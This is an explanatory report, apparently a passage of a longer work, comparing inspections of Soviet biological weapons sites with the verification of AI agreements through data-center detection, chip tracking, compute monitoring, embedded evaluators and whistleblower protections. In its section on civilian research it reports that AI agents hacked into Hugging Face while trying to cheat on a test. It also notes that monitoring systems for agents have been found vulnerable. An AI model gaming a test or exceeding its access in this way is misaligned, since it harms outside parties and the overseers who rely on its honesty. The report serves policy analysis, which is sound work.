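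The American and British governments mainly wanted to see the Russian military's institutes. The three sides discussed access to them in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that October, without success. They also negotiated "Rules of the Road" for future visits, which limited each to two days and required all sides to agree on its objectives beforehand. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past programs. The Russians gave theirs only in October, and it fell well short of what the others had expected.

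By then the two Western governments had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed. The diplomats met once more in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never answered. Kelly puts most of the blame on Russia's secrecy but also says all three governments lacked the resolve to continue.

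The visits never reached the military part of the program. In 1999, Davis listed the open questions: what had happened to the stocks of germs for starting wartime production, the plans for using them, and the thousands of people who had worked for Biopreparat.

### Can inspectors expose a dual-use site?

Several of the eight lessons Kelly drew from the visits concern what inspectors need before they arrive. They need good intelligence, because without an honest declaration they have no other way to judge what they are told. The best intelligence came from defectors, including Alibek, who later confirmed that his side had deceived the 1991 team. Inspectors also need a full account of past weapons work. In 1991 the treaty's members had agreed to exchange forms on their past programs, but these covered only research and development since 1946, which Kelly considered far too little. Finally,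 inspectors need clear technical goals that they can check by looking.

An accused government will probably demand equal access to its accusers' sites. Kelly thinks tougher negotiators might have avoided this, although reciprocal access did keep the process going. Surprise is hard to achieve, and staff at the Russian sites had clearly prepared despite the short notice. Under "managed access", hosts may shield some rooms or papers if they can answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. Kelly found that this works only when the hosts cooperate, and that abusing it creates new suspicion.

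Kelly's last three lessons are about people. Teams need a mix of diplomatic, technical and intelligence skills, and the 1991 team had little experience of arms control. Their governments may read technical findings in the light of other intelligence, which partly explains why Western experts disagreed about whether the Russian program was active, dormant or beyond revival. Many directors of the secret work still ran the converted institutes, which made him doubt Moscow's commitment to ending that work.

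The US government drew a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2001. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that US criticism of the draft inspection protocol was well known, but that few states expected Washington to reject the negotiations as well. John Bolton, an under secretary of state, argued in January 2002 that flawed arrangements of this kind would increase the danger of biological warfare because they did not confront the problem effectively. On this view, a cheater could pass an inspection and use the result to defend himself, while honest companies exposed their secrets for nothing. The 1991 visits give this view some support, since Biopreparat reported its performance to its superiors as a success.

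Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, argues that American accusations against other countries strengthened the case for inspections, which could replace loose charges with investigations. She criticizes the United States' alternative proposal, which would have let international teams investigate suspicious outbreaks of disease but not suspicious facilities, and would have left the accused state in control of the area.

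Kelly's position lies between the two. He wanted better inspections, but he doubted that any procedure devised so far could show whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. The visits support his position. They tested specific claims well, because Pasechnik had described particular institutes and the team found evidence there that he was right. They were much less useful for showing that a program had ended, because no number of clean laboratories can rule out weapons work elsewhere. Without Pasechnik's information, the visitors would have found it harder to choose the right buildings and to reject the stories they heard there.

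Biological inspection can be of some use even when access is limited. The 1991 team had two days per site, no usable documents and no samples, but still found contradictions that the hosts had spent weeks trying to prevent. Nobody knows what the team could have found if it had been allowed to take samples and interview junior staff alone.

### What governments claim today

The US government has accused Moscow since at least 1984 of maintaining an offensive biological program. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a US report from that year on Soviet compliance with arms treaties, which made the charge. The US repeated it against Russia in 2005, according to Arms Control Today (2005). The April 2025 compliance report from the US State Department (2025) still has a separate entry for Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention, as it does for China, North Korea and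 Iran. These are one government's judgments rather than the findings of an international inspection.

In 2016 Zilinskas warned that Russia might start work on a new generation of biological weapons. He cited Vladimir Putin's promise of new weapons based on technologies that included "genetics", and the fact that the military's biological institutes and the anti-plague institutes were still closed to outsiders. This evidence shows a possible intention and a lack of access, but it doesn't show that Russia had an active program.

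In October 2026, a laboratory technician from the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died of suspected pneumonic plague. The Indian Express' *US issues urgent Russia travel alert after lab worker Darya Shipilova dies* (2026) reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, urged Russia to share more information. The American officials it quotes treated the case as a public health danger and did not allege a treaty violation.

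Russia rejects the American charges. In April 2021 its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed that year's compliance report as "information noise" and said it lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (2021). Russian officials have since made similar accusations against the United States. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said that more than 300 American and NATO-linked laboratories around the world were violating the BWC. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no supporting documents.

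Alexey Rtishchev, the head of Russia's biological protection troops, made a more specific case in June. *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports his claim that an institute in Kharkiv held large stocks of cholera, tularemia and brucellosis agents. He argued that these must be for weapons because they did not match Ukraine's health problems, such as tuberculosis and diphtheria. Western visitors had also looked for things that did not fit a site's stated purpose, but they had found explosive chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. A list of germs is much weaker evidence, because public health laboratories also study rare diseases.

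Rtishchev also cited documents that Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, published that month. Últimas Noticias' *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania*, which repeats the Russian accusations, says the documents concern American funding for laboratories in more than 30 countries. It says some of these laboratories worked on dangerous viruses with limited oversight. Funding such research is not the same as developing weapons.

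Ukraine denies the accusations. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about violations by Ukraine or the United States, and in November the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation. In 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, complained that neither country had answered Russia's questions, and took their silence as proof that they could not dispute Russia's facts.

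## Could a large AI project be hidden as the Soviet nuclear plants were?

The inspectors who visited Biopreparat's institutes in 1991 already had the addresses. American analysts in the 1950s had a harder job because they were looking for sites that Soviet maps left out. People designing possible treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem, since a government could promise to limit its AI work and then continue it at a secret site.

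Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, usually for weeks or months. Researchers call the processing capacity required "compute" and measure it in chips or total operations. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as the H100, from the American company Nvidia, counts as two.

### What a large training site gives away

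A training site has several signatures:

- Power: the chips draw electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night.
- Heat: nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outside the building.
- Construction: builders clear land, put up large halls and connect them to an electrical substation.
- Purchases: the owner needs thousands of chips, which come from a handful of suppliers.
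- Staff: training a leading model takes hundreds of specialists.

Heat was also Igor Kurchatov's concern about the first site for the Soviet plutonium plant. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, and also suggest checking electricity and customs data. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which routinely uses satellite images to check governments' reports of their nuclear activities.

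Large AI projects have fairly small staffs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that companies listed for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies defined contributors differently and probably left out many people who would also know something, such as those who build and maintain the data centers. Still, an AI project would have far fewer people to keep quiet than a closed Soviet nuclear city, which had about 75,000 residents on average.

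### How much power a training run needs

Suppose a developer wants to run *C* = 5 × 10²⁶ operations in *t* = 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on chips that each perform *r* = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The number of chips needed is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *t*) ≈ 160,000.

If each chip draws *p* = 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment, the site needs

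*P* = *N* × *p* ≈ 225 megawatts.

The assumed speed is about a fifth of the H100's theoretical maximum for 8-bit arithmetic. Chips fall short of their maximum because they spend time waiting for data. If they ran at twice the assumed speed, the site would need half the power.

The figure for power per chip is also reasonable. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. *Methodology*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centers, adds 14 percent for other computer equipment, for a total of almost 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other losses would raise the whole site's demand to between 270 and 315 megawatts.

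Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, so this one would cost about $8.5 billion. Spending that much would also leave evidence in contracts, loans and deliveries.

A slower run needs a smaller site. Spread over a full year, the same 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 40,000 chips and 55 megawatts. Inspectors therefore could not set one power threshold and assume that every site below it was harmless.

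Analysts could also use a known site's electricity supply to estimate the most computing it could have done. American analysts tried a similar calculation for Soviet enrichment plants, but they didn't know how much electricity the plants needed for each kilogram of enriched uranium. The equivalent figure for AI is much easier to find because chip manufacturers publish the speed and power use of their products. The estimate would still be an upper limit, because a site can stand idle or do other work.

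### How researchers find data centers from public sources

Several existing data centers are much larger than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for the AI company Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. That is close to Charles Reeves's 1959 estimate for the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

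These figures are each site's maximum power draw, which it does not always reach. A data center is also not necessarily devoted to a single training run.

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. They then search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In one case they had read only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They spotted a large area of freshly cleared land in images of the county, then confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

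Local permits are often just as useful. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup generators usually burn diesel, and the permit application lists the generators and their capacity.

If the researchers don't know how many chips a site has, they estimate its power from the cooling equipment:

computing power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / overhead.

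The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

The method can also go badly wrong. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon data centers can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

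The researchers' six sources for the Abilene site put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147. Overall, they think about 80 percent of their estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin, an estimate of 225 megawatts means roughly 160 to 315. They adjusted their cooling model to fit some of the same data they use to check it, so its errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger.

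Public tracking of AI computing power is improving but is far from complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems from public data and estimated that they represented only 10 to 20 percent of the total performance of such systems. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data center database covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since much of it may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find and to which Epoch has given less attention.

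The larger problem with this evidence is that most of these owners were not hiding their sites. Many of the sites belong to companies that announced them, in a country that publishes permits. Finding them is weak evidence that researchers could find a site that a government wanted to keep secret.

### What size of site could escape notice

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research group, tried to estimate how small a data center could be before outsiders would probably miss it. They compared eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development. One, a 2025 study from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes satellite and aerial surveillance, power-use monitoring, whistleblower protection and human intelligence. Most of the others have similar lists. None of the eight assesses whether these measures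 would still work if a dangerous project needed only a small site.

By one estimate, satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but the building needs large cooling towers. These would look out of place, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to about 18,000 square meters have one. Smaller data centers use the same kinds of cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings.

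This threshold comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images, and it found every one in his sample above 10 megawatts. It missed four, all 3.2 megawatts or less. His sample was small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better than one researcher with public images. But even with a high detection rate, inspectors would have to investigate every false alarm.

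The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's findings alongside the time each site would take to complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. They assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, slightly less than in the example above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for the run | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 5 months | High, and concealment would be difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
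| 1,000 | 1 MW | 40 years | Much lower |

A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would therefore be far too slow for this run. Whether that is reassuring depends on what a treaty forbids. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach the highest limit but three days to reach the lowest.

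Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner were actively hiding it. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain, and they do not say how long such a site would stay hidden.

Baker and colleagues rely less on satellites. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, because a determined government could get around them. They instead describe six "layers" of verification, each of which should be able to detect violations on its own: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

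To find hidden sites, inspectors would combine human sources with records of each chip's chain of custody. They would check the location and ownership of randomly chosen chips, from the factory to their destruction. In theory, this would work wherever the chips were and however small the building. Chips sold before the records began would be a problem, though inspectors could perhaps trace many of them afterwards.

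Human sources need no new technology. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection exposed Biopreparat. But Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three human layers "unclear", because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. AI could also take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could reveal the project.

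### What chip records show

Outsiders know much more about who owns the world's AI chips than about where the chips are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the data centers of only 15 percent.

Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.12 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use this number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden site. The limit is generous, since reaching it would require a single owner to have all the missing chips.

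The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the group's scenario of the same name, reports the group's estimate that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips if they agreed to do so, using the sales records of chip designers and manufacturers. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, nearly twice as many as the training run in the example needs. But the group argues that a secret project with such a small share of the world's compute would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

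Both estimates depend on sales records, which smuggling can make incomplete. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, roughly the low end of the range. Anything above that is inferred from smuggling thought to have gone undetected.

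An earlier working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, from the think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Both ranges are wide, which suggests that it would be hard to verify a treaty by counting chips.

Smuggling may also show up in trade statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The institute considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as differences in how they classify the same goods.

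Unlike a national estimate, procurement records can identify particular buyers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts and routed them through companies without the proper credentials. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a leading model.

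Most of this evidence became public months or years after the chips had moved. It also does not show that anyone gathered the smuggled chips in one place, since many probably went to ordinary businesses and laboratories.

### Why detection may get harder

Chips and training methods are both improving, so each year a developer needs less power to build a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, the 225-megawatt run would need about 55 megawatts after three years.

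Better training methods would reduce the power further by reducing the number of operations needed for the same ability. If that number halved every year, for example, the run would need about 7 megawatts after three years, which is below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites. Inspectors looking for a single large building might then find nothing unusual, though chip records and whistleblowers would still be as useful.

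Ordinary data centers also make a hidden AI project harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. An electricity company would see an unexplained 10-megawatt load, but could not tell from the load alone that it came from AI.

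The largest projects, however, are becoming easier to see. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A hidden project could not easily keep up with that growth. It could still be dangerous if the danger comes from reaching some fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper every year, rather than from having the most advanced AI.

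### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The largest AI projects would use too much electricity for any government to hide their existence. Epoch AI has estimated that an American national project could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need about 38 gigawatts, nearly fifty times what San Diego uses, although newer chips would need less.

For smaller projects, the closest Soviet precedent is the switch to power-saving gas centrifuges, which American analysts missed. Inspectors could similarly miss the effect of better chips if they kept using an old figure for the power a training run needs. They can look up a new chip's performance, but not the training methods that companies keep secret.

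Inspectors today would have a large advantage over the CIA because the most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in a few countries, whereas the Soviet Union could make its own nuclear equipment out of foreigners' sight. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible for now, so inspectors could count new chips where they are made.

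Anyone can also buy satellite images, while the CIA had to send pilots over Soviet territory. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in China. But the institute's database still covers mostly American sites, and inspectors could not expect every government to publish building permits.

On this evidence, outsiders would probably find a 225-megawatt training site even if its owner tried to hide it, but they would be much less likely to find a hidden site with 10,000 chips. They also could not learn what a data center's chips were doing just by finding it.

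Inspectors would also have less time than the CIA did. Krasnoyarsk-26 made plutonium for decades, so American analysts could learn its purpose years late and still use the information. The training run in the example lasts 90 days, and its product is a computer file that the owner can copy and move elsewhere. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the site during construction, but even the largest AI data centers can go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

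## Could dangerous AI work be hidden inside openly civilian research?

Outsiders can know an AI company's address and where its data centers are without knowing what it is training. Analysts who could see only the buildings at Biopreparat's sites had a similar problem. Civilian and dangerous uses are even harder to separate in AI, because both can rely on the same finished model as well as the same buildings and equipment.

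### The same model for both purposes

A plant that switched a fermenter from pesticide to anthrax had to change the microbe, seal the rooms and find somewhere to dry the product. A user may only need to type different instructions to switch an AI model from defending computers to attacking them, and the chips, code and staff stay the same.

*US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026), a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives an example. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organizations, which were using it to find and fix vulnerabilities in their software that an attacker could use to break in.

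Biology has the same overlap. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. It cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which concluded that general-purpose models can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including laboratory instructions and help troubleshooting experiments. According to that report, it is much less certain how far this raises the actual risk, since there are still practical barriers to making an effective weapon.

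Safety work makes dangerous AI research harder to recognize. Developers test whether their models could help someone hack a company or build a bioweapon. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that if a model seems very capable, developers may make it refuse such tasks for the general public. Someone who saw staff asking a model about dangerous pathogens couldn't tell from the questions whether they were testing it or designing a weapon. Biopreparat's managers had to invent defensive explanations for their experiments, but AI companies really do such testing and publish some of the results.

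A treaty that banned AI work by its purpose would therefore have the same weakness as the BWC. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a paper published by NTI, defends the convention's intent-based definition of a biological weapon because new technology does not make it obsolete. But the paper also identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the convention's critical weakness. A limit on the number of operations used in training would be easier to check, though it would go out of date as training methods improved.

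AI work can also be dangerous when nobody intends harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An inspector could have asked OpenAI's staff about the test's purpose, received an honest answer, and still not learned of the danger.

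### Ways to find out what a laboratory does

The table shows the main ways to learn what a known laboratory is doing, and how far each had come by December 2026.

| Method | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what chips compute | Undeclared training | Proposed |
| Reading training records | How a company built a model | A few evaluators have access |
| Evaluators inside companies | Dangerous abilities and weak controls | Started at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI |
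| Outside audits | Whether safety practices work | Promised by six companies |
| Private staff interviews | Work that managers do not mention | Proposed by evaluators |
| Whistleblower laws | Dangers that a company hides | In force in California and the EU |
| US–China incident channel | Serious accidents | Agreed, being set up |

### What the chips are computing

Baker and colleagues propose that the owner of a data center declare its large computing jobs, so that inspectors can check the chips' activity against the declarations. Inspectors could record the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared job should produce. They could also measure the chips' power use with sensors placed outside the chips. An undeclared job might slow the declared work or make the chips use more power than that work needs.

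At a large site, even a small measuring error could leave room for a lot of hidden work. Let *N* be the number of chips, *r* the useful operations each performs per second, *T* the length of the inspection period, and *e* the share of the site's computing that inspectors cannot account for. The owner could then hide up to

*H* = *e* × *N* × *r* × *T*.

The training run in the previous section used 160,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If inspectors could not account for 10 percent of that, the owner could hide 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is two-fifths of the example run, or twenty runs of the maximum size under a treaty that limited each run to 10²⁵ operations. The 10 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured how accurate such inspections would be at a site whose owner was cheating.

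Inspectors could also use software to tell whether a site was training a model or doing inference, which means running a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a classifier that would do this using power draw, network traffic and similar measurements. Inspectors would briefly see the code of an approved job, measure the chips while it ran, and check whether later measurements differed.

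Such classifiers have worked in experiments, but not against an owner trying to fool them. A government could run its training less efficiently so that the chips seemed to be doing inference. In the paper's example, the 90-day run would then take either 180 days or twice as many chips, 320,000. A government that badly wanted the model might accept the delay or the extra chips.

Even a perfect classifier would not show what a model was for. The chips could behave the same way whether a company was training a model to design medicines or toxins. Baker and colleagues suggest that secured chips could run safety tests directly on declared models. These tests could reveal a dangerous ability, but inspectors would still not know whether anyone planned to use it.

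### Evaluators inside the companies

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, the steps are voluntary and the accord signaled that there would be no government regulation for now.

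Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The foreigners who visited Biopreparat in 1991 had far less access.

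METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Excluding customer data protects privacy but limits what the evaluators can learn about how customers use a model. If a weapons laboratory used a civilian model through an ordinary account, much of the evidence would probably be in that data.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly, without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

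Insiders may be able to disclose little of what they learn, as a METR report published on 5 November shows. METR examined data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In September, during the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this awkward conclusion, but its redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

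Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot check them without seeing the redacted text.

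OpenAI signed agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see source code, training data, unfinished models and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

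These evaluators mainly check whether a model might deceive the company. To find a weapons project, they would need to check whether the company was deceiving them. They would have to choose their own questions and look at work the company hadn't shown them. Some researchers have proposed continuous audits designed to withstand deception, but neither company has announced anything that strict.

Independence is another difficulty, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

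The science of evaluation is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Even so, METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

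### Employees who speak up

People who work on a model every day are more likely than an evaluator to notice an unexplained project. In 2024, eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who raised concerns publicly. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reported at the time that employees who broke broad confidentiality agreements risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had removed clauses that let it take back stock options and required employees to stay silent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

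OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and said managers told him they were firing him because of how he communicated with it. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said managers told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations.

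OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the firings had anything to do with their raising safety concerns. It didn't say what they had done, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers said the firings had frightened their former colleagues. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, because the remaining staff also don't know exactly what the three did.

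The law now protects some of these disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars leading AI developers from punishing certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers able to deal with it. SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among these recipients. The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. But the act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would help least with a secret weapons project.

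In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which could let evaluators hear from employees who would never go to the authorities. Courts could learn more than evaluators or the authorities, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

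### Military work and civilian laboratories

A government that secretly directed a civilian AI laboratory would be the closest parallel to Biopreparat. Public evidence from the United States and China shows armed forces using civilian AI, which is much less than a hidden weapons program.

In March 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the US military from using its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the White House rejected any limits and banned the model from all military use. The company held that a developer may refuse dangerous uses of its product. The opposing argument is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, not the company that sells it.

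If Anthropic had accepted the government's terms, outsiders might have learned much less about what the military wanted to do with the company's models. Later that spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations, partly on grounds of national security. The government had already banned Anthropic's models from military use, and now it was also trying to influence who could use one of them for civilian work.

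The Chinese government promotes "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian and military organizations. American officials cite it as a reason to distrust Chinese civilian research. Chinese officials reply that other countries, including the United States, also combine civilian and military resources. Because the policy is public, it is not a cover, but outsiders cannot learn from it which laboratories do military work.

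Military researchers may not even need a civilian laboratory's cooperation, so interviewing its staff might not reveal their work. In 2024, researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a question-answering tool. They had built it by adapting Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets people download. Meta's terms prohibited military use, though later that year the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

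The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI accidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

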